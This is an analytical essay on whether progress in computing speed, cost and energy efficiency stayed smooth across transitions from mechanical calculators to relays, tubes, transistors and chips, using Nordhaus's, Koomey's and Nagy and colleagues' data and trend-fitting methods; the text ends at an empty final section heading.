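# Does progress in computing hardware stay smooth when the underlying technology changes?

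## The question, and how progress is measured

Since the nineteenth century, engineers have built computing hardware from gears and levers, then relays (switches that an electromagnet moves), vacuum tubes, transistors, and then integrated circuits, which put many transistors on a single piece of silicon. Each change was a technology transition, in which a new way of performing a function replaced one that worked on a different principle. Over the same period, computing became much faster and cheaper. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) estimated the total gain over calculation by hand at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used.

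Many accounts describe that gain as one steady trend that the transitions did not change. In some other fields, a new method seems to have made progress much faster. If both descriptions are right, computing differed from those fields in some way, and anyone forecasting the effect of a new kind of chip needs to know what the difference was.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns, one of which is that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The post was published on 2 February 2022 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change for what it can teach about artificial intelligence. By faster progress, Korzekwa means that performance takes less time to double, not just that it makes a one-off gain. His examples include Atlantic crossings, optical fibre and lasers. He calls Moore's Law and related trends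 in computer hardware an "obvious counterexample" because they "remain remarkably smooth across major changes in underlying technology".

He wrote the post to present these claims and did not try to justify them. He had looked for some counterexamples but had done no serious statistics, and he thought there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the claims was mostly wrong. He called the speed-up pattern less robust than the others.

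Korzekwa's sample is also skewed, as he says himself. Most of it came from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), for which researchers at AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain sudden jumps. Their case studies cover ships, bridges, rifles and chess programs, but not the speed or price of computing hardware. In a LessWrong comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a reader objected that such a sample misses technologies that developed without a jump, and gave computers as an example. Korzekwa replied that the objection was "basically right".

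The claim about other fields is an impression from a biased collection, and the claim about computing is a single sentence with no figures, though either could still be true.

### What Moore's Law counts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research and development at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit to get the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises. The cost per component was then lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore judged that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on a line through just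 five data points, according to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015). The forecast still did well. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* reports that in 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, about half the number he forecast.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better design of circuits and devices, mostly by wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected design to add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from design, he thought growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

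By Moore's Law, most people now mean the two-year version. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) defines it as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Moore's Law is an odd choice as the standard example of a steady trend, because its growth rate halved within about a decade of Moore first stating it. Chips were silicon integrated circuits both before and after that change.

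Moore's Law has a more basic problem as the counterexample. It counts components per integrated circuit, and relay calculators and vacuum-tube computers contain no integrated circuits, so it cannot show what happened when tubes replaced relays or when transistors replaced tubes. The counterexample therefore depends on Korzekwa's "related" trends, which use measures that exist for every kind of machine.

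Three such measures matter most:

- Speed is the number of computations a machine performs per second.
- Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar.
- Energy efficiency is the number of computations per kilowatt-hour, the inverse of the energy each operation uses.

Even speed is somewhat hard to define over a long period. Nordhaus measures how many times a machine can complete a standard set of tasks in a given time, with hand calculation set at 1. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. But the set of tasks changes from addition and little else for the earliest machines to a suite of demanding programs for recent ones, so the long series joins several different measures in sequence.

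For several decades, transistor count, speed and energy use improved together, because shrinking a transistor also made it faster and less power-hungry. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. According to IEEE Spectrum, it broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors became small enough to leak current even while switched off. Manufacturers kept shrinking them, mainly to make them cheaper. Progress measured by transistor count can therefore look smooth even in years when speed gains slowed.

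Transistor counts and computer speed have grown at different rates. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that transistor counts on microprocessors doubled every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, while the speed of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. The popular saying that computing performance doubles every 18 months, which is often attributed to Moore although he never said it, closely matches the second figure.

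Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times for machine learning processors of 2.3 years for speed, 2.1 for price-performance and 3.0 for energy efficiency. At those rates, performance per dollar grows 27-fold in ten years and performance per watt grows tenfold. Estimates also depend on which prices and chips are used. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which weights each chip by what buyers spent on it and corrects for inflation, gives a price-performance doubling time of 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. Anyone who calls progress in computing smooth therefore has to specify the measure and the years.

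### Level jumps and rate changes

A trend is the path of a measure over time, and its yearly growth rate usually describes it well enough. A technology transition can leave the trend unchanged, cause a level jump (a sudden gain after which progress continues at its old rate), or cause a rate change (a lasting rise or fall in the growth rate, with or without a jump at the start).

Suppose performance doubles every two years and the best existing device scores 1 when a new technology arrives. In the table below, a level jump means that the first new device scores 8. A rate change means that the first new device is no better than the old one, but performance then doubles every year.

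| Years after the transition | No change | Level jump | Rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| 12 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |

The level jump is worth six years of progress, since the old trend would have needed six years to reach a factor of 8. The lead stays at six years because both paths then grow at the same pace. The rate change gives no advantage at first, but after six years it has brought a factor of 64 where the old trend gave 8, and its lead keeps growing.

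The two cases coincide at year six, so someone with one measurement from the day before the transition and another from six years later could not tell which had happened, even though forecasts beyond that point depend heavily on the difference. A claim that a new technology sped up progress therefore needs several measurements after the transition. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a working rule for this. The researchers mostly keep their estimate of the trend after one surprising gain, and they generally start a new, faster trend only after a second in a row.

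Converting a jump into years takes one formula. Let *r* be the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the measure, which equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time. Let *G* be the factor by which the new device beats what the old trend predicted for that date. Then

years of progress = ln(*G*) / *r*

In the example, *r* is 0.693 / 2, or 0.347, and ln(8) is 2.08, so dividing ln(8) by *r* gives six years. AI Impacts uses a version that starts from the last recorded device and subtracts the time that has passed since. If the best earlier device is two years old and the new one is eight times better, the new one is four years ahead of schedule (six minus two). Without the subtraction, a long pause followed by ordinary catching up would count as a jump.

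Whether progress looks smooth depends on the old growth rate as much as on the new device. An eightfold gain equals six years of progress on a trend that doubles every two years, but about 209 years on a trend that grows by 1% a year. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. On a two-year doubling trend, a moderate jump requires a 32-fold gain and a large one requires a gain of about a million billion times. Large jumps by this measure are therefore unlikely in modern computing, so their absence is weak evidence that the transitions were minor.

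The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on which past trend it is compared with. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department announced in 1946, was about a thousand times faster than the relay machines before it, according to Koomey and colleagues. With a two-year doubling time, that gain would take 20 years. But Nordhaus estimated in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of his study, that computing had improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take 300 years. The comparison is rough because the ENIAC figure measures raw speed and Nordhaus was estimating efficiency, but better measures are unlikely to close a gap that wide.

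### Reading a logarithmic chart

Charts of long-run computing progress almost always use a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal factors. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a change in the rate appears as a bend. There is no practical alternative, because on an ordinary axis a trillionfold gain would flatten everything but the last few years into the baseline. However, the logarithmic scale also makes small changes hard to see.

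On a chart 12 centimetres tall that covers 12 orders of magnitude, each centimetre is a factor of ten, so the eightfold jump from the example is 9 millimetres high. If the doubling time falls from two years to one and a half, ten years of progress bring a factor of about 100 instead of 32. Anyone buying computers would notice the difference, but on the chart the line ends up only 5 millimetres higher. Scatter in real data can hide a shift that small. Among the computers that came to market from 1959 to 1961, Koomey and colleagues found a difference of about two orders of magnitude between those that used the most and the least electricity, which is two centimetres on the chart.

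In their own series, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years on average from 1946 to 2009, a gain of about a trillionfold. In the vacuum-tube years, up to 1958, the doubling time was 1.35 years. Progress was even faster during the shift from tubes to transistors, then slowed while manufacturers were building computers from separate transistors. By this measure, the pace changed in both directions around a technology transition, which a single trend line through all 63 years doesn't show.

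A chart can also hide a larger change in the growth rate if it starts too late. Nordhaus estimated that computer power grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, after a century of slow growth before the war. Joining the first point of the whole series to the last gives about 20% a year, which is far too fast for the first period and far too slow for the second. The break is plain on a chart that goes back to the 1840s but doesn't appear on one that begins with ENIAC.

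The remedy is to calculate the growth rate separately for each period and compare the results. This brings the opposite risk, since a short period with scattered data will often show a change of pace that is only noise. Another commenter under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thought the exercise hopeless because anyone free to choose the technology, time window and metric can find any pattern in history, and any curve looks smooth from close enough. That goes too far, but it is a good reason to choose the measure and the periods before looking at the growth rates. The periods are not hard to choose for computing, because the technology transitions already divide the record.

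## Computing speed and cost through successive technologies, 1850 to 2006

The best-known evidence that computing kept improving through every technology transition is a chart in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001). It plots the price-performance of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured in instructions per second per inflation-adjusted $1,000. The machines belong to five technologies, from mechanical devices to integrated circuits.

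On Kurzweil's figures, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. These are logarithmic growth rates of 23%, 35% and 69% a year, so the rate tripled over the century. His explanation is that each technology grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential and another takes over, and he expects the same to happen after silicon. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six other trends to see whether progress in information technology follows a steepening curve.

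The claim that progress in computing stayed smooth could therefore mean that the growth rate was constant, which Kurzweil's own figures contradict, or that the rate changed, but not at the technology transitions. To check the second meaning, we need a growth rate for each period and dates for each technology. Kurzweil's three doubling times are too coarse for that, since his first period runs to 1950 and combines mechanical calculators, relay machines and the first electronic computers.

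The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has extended the chart to cover more than 120 years, with recent AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 near the top. It spans a gain of 10 million trillion times, or a doubling about every 1.9 years. Jurvetson plots only the machines with the best price-performance of their day and leaves out thousands of others, including everything Intel made in the previous 13 years. The chart is therefore a record series, which keeps only results better than every earlier one. A record series can never fall, and a period without progress appears only as a wider gap between two points. Each mark on the vertical axis is a factor of 100, so a tenfold jump moves a point only half the distance between marks. The chart is good evidence that progress never stopped for long, but it isn't enough to establish what happened at any particular transition.

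Some of the points are also doubtful. One of the earliest is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which the chart places in the late 1890s, although Babbage designed it in the 1830s. Nordhaus notes that nobody built it in Babbage's lifetime, so its speed and price can only be guesses.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi argues that the common versions of Moore's Law never fitted the data, including the version in which computing power at a fixed cost doubles every 18 months. He thinks they became popular partly because people could reinterpret the law and select the data that suited it.

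Moore's own 1975 paper is one of Tuomi's examples. In 1965, Moore had counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chip available. His last data point was a memory device with 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but used about 64,000 in his calculations, roughly the number that doubling every year since 1959 would have produced. By 1979, Moore was drawing the trend as an upper limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell one to three orders of magnitude below it.

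Kurzweil's essay already answered the objection to Moore's Law as a measure. He preferred speed per dollar to component counts because it also captures improvements in how engineers design computers. The objection about selection remains. Kurzweil chose famous machines, and a machine often becomes famous because it was unusually good for its time.

### How Nordhaus measured speed and cost

Nordhaus's 2007 study is a much better test. It covers 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus onward, including every device for which he could find at least minimal data on price and performance. He started with data from Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who had made similar comparisons. In a 2002 draft, Nordhaus reports that some of Moravec's data were inaccurate, so he set out to verify all of it from original sources. For computers from 1945 to 1961, he relied mainly on US Army technical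 manuals.

The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Speed estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he joined several. For devices up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add numbers, which a formula by Moravec converts into a general measure of computing power. The formula divides the information a machine handles in one operation by the average time per operation. The amount of information depends on the machine's memory and the length of its numbers, and the average time is based on seven additions for every multiplication.

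From the Second World War to around 1975, Nordhaus mostly used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966:

Knight's index = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles as one unit. The 2002 draft gives the formula as a summary of a more complex one and takes the square root of the whole ratio. The published article omits the square root. Knight based his weights on the mix of operations in about 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM computers. Nordhaus could find no trace of Knight's data, so the measure that covers most of the vacuum-tube and transistor years is hard to recheck.

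For later machines he used benchmarks, standard programs that test a whole system. Dhrystone, a short program, covers 1984 to 1990, and a suite called SPEC covers 1993 onwards. He put the different benchmarks on one scale by comparing each machine with the VAX 11-780 minicomputer, which he rated at about 150 million times the speed of hand calculation.

The cost of a computation depends on what the machine costs to own and run, and on how much it computes in that time. Nordhaus assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and he added estimates of operating costs. The hourly capital cost is then

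price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000

A $1 million machine therefore has a capital cost of $100 an hour, or about 2.8 cents a second. If it performs a million computations a second in Nordhaus's units, a million computations cost 2.8 cents plus operating costs. The same work takes 278 hours by hand, which Nordhaus estimates would cost $458 in 2006 prices. From 1850 to 2006, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

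He applied the same interest rate, depreciation and hours of use to every machine, so errors in those assumptions mostly do not affect the growth rates. They would matter if one technology was idle much more than the next, or wore out much faster.

### Growth rates before and after each transition

Nordhaus then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let it bend in 1945 and every ten years after. The table gives the rate of decline in each period. The t-statistic is the size of the bend divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 means chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The last column lists the technologies in each period, based on Nordhaus's dates.

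| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Halving time | t-statistic of the bend at the start | Technologies in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 116 years | – | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical; relays 1939–44; vacuum tubes from 1942 |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 6.8 | Vacuum tubes; electromechanical to 1950 |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 0.2 | Vacuum tubes to 1961; transistors from 1956 |
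| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 0.6 | Transistors; microprocessors from 1971 |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.9 | Transistors to 1979; microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 6.3 | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 | Microprocessors |

Logarithmic rates of decline are larger than the equivalent percentage falls. A logarithmic rate of 45.1% a year means the price drops by 36% in a year, and a rate of 74.3% means it drops by 52%.

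Nordhaus calls the enormous break in 1945 the major surprise of the study. Before it, cost fell so slowly that the estimated rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mechanical calculators did help, making a clerk about six times as fast in a 1909 test by the Burroughs company. But later machines added little to that gain, and the typical device of 1900 to 1939 was only about 18 times as powerful as hand calculation. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

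Nordhaus's statistical test puts the most likely date of the break at 1944, although the years on either side are also consistent with the data. Relay machines appear in his sample from 1939 to 1944 and vacuum tubes from 1942, so he can't separate their effects. Stored programs, which let a computer hold its instructions in memory, arrived at about the same time. Whichever mattered most, the growth rate changed greatly when electronic computers replaced calculators. Korzekwa's counterexample is therefore false as a general statement about technology transitions in computing.

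This break is barely visible in Kurzweil's chart. A doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a gain of about 10,000 times, whereas Nordhaus's regression gives a gain of about 12 times for the same years. Part of the difference is probably that Kurzweil plotted outstanding machines while Nordhaus fitted a line through a large sample. The segments of Nordhaus's line also have to meet at each bend, so a sudden gain in the early 1940s would mostly show up as faster growth after 1945.

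Korzekwa's claim fits the next two transitions better. Transistors entered Nordhaus's sample in 1956, and the yearly fall in cost went from 45.1% before 1955 to 42.5% after it. The change in trend in 1965, when integrated circuits were starting to spread, is also small compared with its standard error. Nordhaus doesn't treat integrated circuits as a separate technology, so only the date links them to that change. Progress didn't visibly speed up at either transition, and if anything it slowed slightly.

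The standard errors are large, though, which weakens the evidence. For the bend in 1955, the 95% range runs from a speed-up of 19 percentage points to a slowdown of 24. If the rate before 1955 was 45.1%, the halving time afterwards could have been from about 1.1 to 3.3 years. The range for 1965 is nearly as wide. The regression therefore can't rule out changes large enough to matter a great deal to a forecaster.

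It is also a poor tool for finding level jumps. If transistors had cut costs tenfold in a single step between 1955 and 1965, that would add 23 percentage points to the average yearly rate for the decade. The steady-looking 42.5% could in principle combine such a jump with much slower progress before and after it.

The estimated rate fell at each of the three bends between 1945 and 1985. Together these slowdowns cut the rate by more than half, although none is clearly significant by itself and the one in 1975 comes close. As a check, Nordhaus compared the median machine of each decade with that of the next and found that cost fell by 42.7% a year from the 1950s to the 1960s, 31.1% from the 1960s to the 1970s, and 28.8% from the 1970s to the 1980s. This slowdown is milder than the one in the first estimate. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown began or what caused it.

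The slower growth in transistor counts that Moore predicted in 1975 probably doesn't explain the earlier slowdown, because the cost of computing fell faster than ever after 1985, even though transistor counts never went back to doubling every year.

### What changed in 1985

The bend in 1985 is the largest in the table, and no new way of computing explains it. Nordhaus counts the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, as a separate stage, but a microprocessor is an integrated circuit made of silicon transistors and works on the same principle as the circuits before it. Even if it counts as a technology transition, the delay needs explaining, because the first microprocessor dates from 1971 and the slowest decade of progress since the war came after it. Nordhaus points out that the huge gains of the three decades before his study came from improving one technology,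 with a basic computer design from 1946 and chips that descend from that first microprocessor.

The break might be an illusion, because Nordhaus's performance measures change at about the same time. Measurements based on Knight's formula stop in the early 1970s, and the Dhrystone benchmark starts in 1984. If the newer benchmarks favoured newer machines, progress would seem to speed up even if it hadn't.

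This is unlikely to be the main explanation because the break is so large. Over ten years, the difference between 21.6% and 74.3% a year compounds to a factor of 194. Nordhaus had a colleague test the whole chain of measures by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell PC. Using Moravec's formula on the results, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion times in the chained index. Errors in different decades could still cancel out, but a false gain close to a factor of 194 would need a false loss of similar size elsewhere in the chain.

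Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, shows the same trend and doesn't depend on any benchmark. The median machine's clock speed grew by 4.2% a year from the 1970s to the 1980s and by 30% a year from the 1980s to the 1990s.

Benchmarks disagree with each other, but by less than this. When Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 PCs over 11 months, performance per dollar grew by 24% a year on one and 38% on the other. From 1992 to 2002, growth was 52% a year on one PC benchmark and 62% on his own index.

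Other economists' estimates are lower still. Two studies of personal computers in the 1990s found that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 37% to 38% a year, compared with Nordhaus's figure of 57.5% for 1990 to 2002. One reason is that people who buy a computer pay for more than computing. In late 2005, a Dell that sold for $809 contained a processor worth $218. The gap between the estimates makes the exact rates in the table uncertain, but the two studies start after 1985, so they can't be used to check whether the break is real.

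The arrival of personal computers is a more promising explanation. From the 1970s to the 1980s, the memory of the median machine in Nordhaus's sample fell by half and its computing power only doubled, as we would expect if small, cheap machines were joining a sample of mostly large ones. Early personal computers were slow as well as cheap, so they may have held back measured progress at first and then sped it up as their processors caught up with those of larger machines.

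If so, the burst after 1985 partly made up for the slump before it. Averaged over 1975 to 1995, cost fell by 48% a year, close to the 45.1% of the first postwar decade. But catching up can't fully explain the burst, since cost fell by 60.8% a year after 1995, still faster than in any decade before 1985. Some of the change looks like a lasting rise in the growth rate, and it happened without a technology transition. Nordhaus doesn't explain it, remarking only that such rapid growth in a fairly stable industry, with a largely unchanged design, should interest economists who study how industries work.

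### Energy per computation

Koomey's series on energy efficiency begins with the vacuum-tube computers of 1946, so it does not include the earlier break that dominates Nordhaus's results. Koomey (2010) does list a "big jump" from tubes to transistors among his main results. Progress slowed again afterwards, so the transition raised efficiency without a lasting change in the rate of improvement.

Nordhaus's cost data show no comparable jump, perhaps because replacing a vacuum tube with a transistor saved power immediately, whatever the transistor cost to make. Unlike a tube, a transistor doesn't have to keep a filament hot. The same transition can therefore look smooth in cost and abrupt in power use.

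Apart from that jump, energy efficiency improved in much the same way within each technology. Koomey (2011) found that the changes that made computers faster also made them more efficient, whether they used tubes, separate transistors or microprocessors. Smaller tubes stored less electric charge, and smaller transistors needed fewer electrons to switch.

Koomey's single exponential trend for all computers from 1946 to 2009 has an R² of 0.983, so it accounts for 98.3% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. This is weak evidence that the growth rate hardly changed, because efficiency rose so far over the period that R² could be high even if the rate had varied.

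If the cost of computing had followed Nordhaus's six postwar rates exactly, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of cost at five-year intervals from 1945 to 2005 would have an R² of 0.98, even though the halving time varied between 0.9 and 3.2 years. Yet the cost in 1985 would be about 14 times what the line predicts, which puts computing six years behind the fitted trend.

In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey went back to the data from his 2011 paper and looked at the years after 2000 separately. He found that efficiency at peak output had been doubling only every 2.6 years. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* cites a similar figure of 2.5 years by 2015, from a later article by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger. At the average pace of 1946 to 2009, efficiency improves about 83-fold in ten years, but with a doubling time of 2.6 years it improves only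 14-fold. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Manufacturers were still making chips from silicon transistors, so this large change in the growth rate, like the one in 1985, happened without a technology transition.

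## Whether the long computing trend is one curve or several

If computing progress sped up over the long run, the growth rate may have risen gradually, which would appear on a logarithmic chart as a single line curving upward. Or the rate may have stayed steady for decades and then switched to a faster one, which would appear as straight segments that meet at corners. A technology transition that changed the growth rate should produce a corner near its date.

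A chart in *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for information technology, plots performance per dollar as straight segments. It doubles every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with "discrete electronics", and every year with very-large-scale integration, which packs a great many transistors onto one chip. The segments' dates don't match their names well, though the names suggest that each technology set its own pace. The discrete-electronics segment runs from 1955 to 1985, so it includes integrated circuits and the first microprocessors. The yearly doubling starts in 1985, well into the silicon era.

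The pre-transistor segment, from 1890 to 1960, also spans the break that Nordhaus found around 1945. Doubling every seven years for 70 years gives a 1,024-fold gain. Nordhaus's growth rates, close to zero before 1945 and above 40% a year afterwards, compound to a gain of about 1,060-fold over the same period. So we can't determine from the total gain whether progress was steady for 70 years or nearly stagnant for 55 and then very fast for 15.

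### Six series for storage, bandwidth and computation

Nagy and colleagues compared the two readings statistically, using data Koh and Magee published in 2006 on three tasks. Each task had one measure of physical performance and one of performance per inflation-adjusted dollar.

| Task | Physical measure | Cost measure | Successive technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume | Data per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
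| Bandwidth | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single cable, coaxial cable, optical cable |
| Computation | Million instructions per second | Million instructions per second, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

These measures apply to every technology in the table, unlike Moore's component counts. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage and bandwidth series add new evidence, but the computation series are not an independent check on Nordhaus, because AI Impacts lists both data sets as expansions of Moravec's.

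All six are record series. Nagy and colleagues kept only the records because the historical data have many gaps. A record series needs only the leading devices, while an average would depend on which ordinary devices the sources happened to include.

### Testing for a constant growth rate

Koh and Magee had assumed that each measure grew at a constant rate, and fitted the model

log *y*(*t*) = α + β*t* + ε(*t*)

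Here *y* is performance at time *t*, α sets the starting level, β is the logarithmic growth rate, and ε is the error, the distance between a record and the trend line. The model assumes that the trend is straight on a logarithmic scale and that the errors are independent. Nagy and colleagues checked the errors and found that both assumptions failed.

They replaced the straight line with a family of curves:

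log *y*(*t*) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + β*t*)) + ε(*t*)

The shape parameter λ (lambda) controls how the line bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula reduces to the straight line, so a constant growth rate is a special case. Growth slows over time if λ is positive and speeds up if it is negative. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, 0.693 times the size of λ.

In a hypothetical trend with a λ of −0.05 and a doubling time of five years in 1900, the doubling time falls by about 13 days a year. It reaches 3.3 years in 1950, 1.5 years in 2000 and zero in 2044, when performance would be infinite. Such a curve is a hyperbola, and no real device can follow it to the end.

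The errors are not independent, because neighbouring records tend to fall on the same side of the trend. This is hard to avoid in a series of records, since each new record has to beat the last. If one machine is far above the trend, the next record will probably be above it too. A regression that treats the two as separate evidence counts much of the same information twice, which makes its result look more certain than it is.

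To deal with this, Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two errors shrinks as the time between them grows, following exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/ρ), where ρ sets how fast it shrinks. If ρ were five years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.82 and errors ten years apart 0.14. This pattern fitted better than the several others they tried.

Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Doubling times shrank for storage, bandwidth and computation, both in physical performance and per dollar. A constant growth rate therefore describes the long run poorly for all three.

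### Three curves that fit about equally well

Nagy and colleagues also fitted two other kinds of curve. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A two-piece exponential has one constant growth rate up to a breakpoint and a different one after it. Nagy and colleagues estimated the date of the breakpoint from the data and, as in Nordhaus's regression, required the two pieces to meet there, so the curve can't show a sudden jump in level.

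A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits better even when it is no closer to the truth. To correct for this, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log likelihood)

The log likelihood rises as the fit improves, so a lower BIC is better. The simple exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six. In a series of 40 records, each extra parameter would add 3.7 points to the BIC.

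Despite its extra parameter, the two-piece exponential did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. But the differences were small, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that they couldn't rank the three models.

The simple exponential was the only model that clearly did worse than the others, since a likelihood ratio test also rejected it in favour of a two-piece model in every series. The usual version of that test overstates the evidence for a breakpoint found by searching, because even if growth was constant, a search through all possible dates will find one that improves the fit by luck. The comparison with the hyperbola involves no such search, so the case against a constant rate doesn't depend on this test.

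Not everyone who works with these data accepts that the growth rate changed. Koh's co-author Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, described progress in more than 40 long-term cases as "noisy" exponentials, with rates from about 1% to 45% a year. He argued that Moore's forecast succeeded partly because it continued a trend already 50 years old.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also presents constant yearly rates as the long-run norm for individual technologies. It cites Nordhaus's 2007 study as support, which is odd given the size of the break he found. It also reports that different technologies improve at different rates. If so, we'd expect the trend's slope to change abruptly whenever one technology replaces another with a different rate, even if each technology's own rate stays constant.

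### Whether the break around 1944 was real

Nordhaus found his break much as Nagy and colleagues found theirs, by looking for the date when a change of trend best fits the data. He treats it as a real event, the move from mechanical calculators to the ancestors of modern computers. Nagy and colleagues accept that abrupt shifts may have happened, but they explicitly decline to interpret their fitted breakpoints as technological revolutions. They also expect the two-piece curve to forecast badly, because once we allow one change of pace, we have no reason to rule out another.

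They quote Jurvetson's warning to them that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The overlapping dates in *What Next?* illustrate the problem. Estimating the breakpoint from the data avoids picking a convenient date, but Nagy and colleagues still chose to give each series exactly one break, even though the technologies in it had replaced each other two or three times.

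In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Jurvetson describes one long trend and writes that the world wars made no meaningful difference to it. But one of the two clearest breaks in Nordhaus's data falls around the Second World War.

Nordhaus has the better case on this break. His evidence holds even for the best machines, which before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. If the best had reached 100 times by 1940, speed had grown by about 5% a year since 1850, doubling every 13.5 years. From the 1940s to the 1950s, the median machine's speed grew by 47% a year, doubling every 1.5 years. A hyperbola can't turn that sharply, because its doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. If the doubling time fell by 12 years within a decade or two, it would reach zero almost immediately afterwards.

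The pre-war data are poor, but not poor enough to create this break. A threefold error in the 1940 figure would change the pre-war growth rate by only about one percentage point.

Nordhaus's later figures conflict with all three curves because they show growth slowing after 1955 and speeding up again after 1985. Growth never slows on a hyperbola or a steepening double exponential, and a two-piece exponential allows only one change in the growth rate. For computation, several segments describe his data better than any single smooth curve, although the exact dates of the smaller changes in growth rate are uncertain.

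### What a record series leaves out

New technologies often start out worse than the ones they later replace, and a record series leaves out those early versions. Suppose an old technology doubles in performance every two years, while a new one starts at a tenth of the old one's level and doubles every year. The new technology needs about 6.6 years to catch up, and until then it doesn't appear in the series. It enters at the old technology's level, so the records show no dip or jump, only faster growth from that point on.

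A forecaster who tracks only the records loses important information, because the new technology doesn't appear in them until it has overtaken the old one. Measuring the new technology separately could have shown years in advance that it was improving twice as fast.

A series of records can never fall, and it also gives slow periods little weight in a regression. Ten years with a new record every year contribute ten data points, while ten years without a record contribute none. A curve can therefore fit the data well even if it misses a long pause.

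Overstating a machine's performance distorts the data more than understating it. An overstated machine becomes a false record and can push out the genuine records that follow, whereas an understated one may only drop out itself. Nagy and colleagues removed a 2001 AlphaServer after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong. Overstatements matter most where growth is slow. At 5% a year, a threefold overstatement would block genuine records for about 22 years.

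The type of machine that holds a record can also change without any change in the underlying technology. In November 2006, according to Nordhaus, the largest supercomputer was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer on his list. But an IBM supercomputer on sale in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell PC from 2004. Supercomputers would therefore hold the record for speed while PCs held the one for price-performance, although both used silicon integrated circuits. The rise of cheap small computers could steepen the price-performance series without affecting the speed series.

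### Cause and extrapolation

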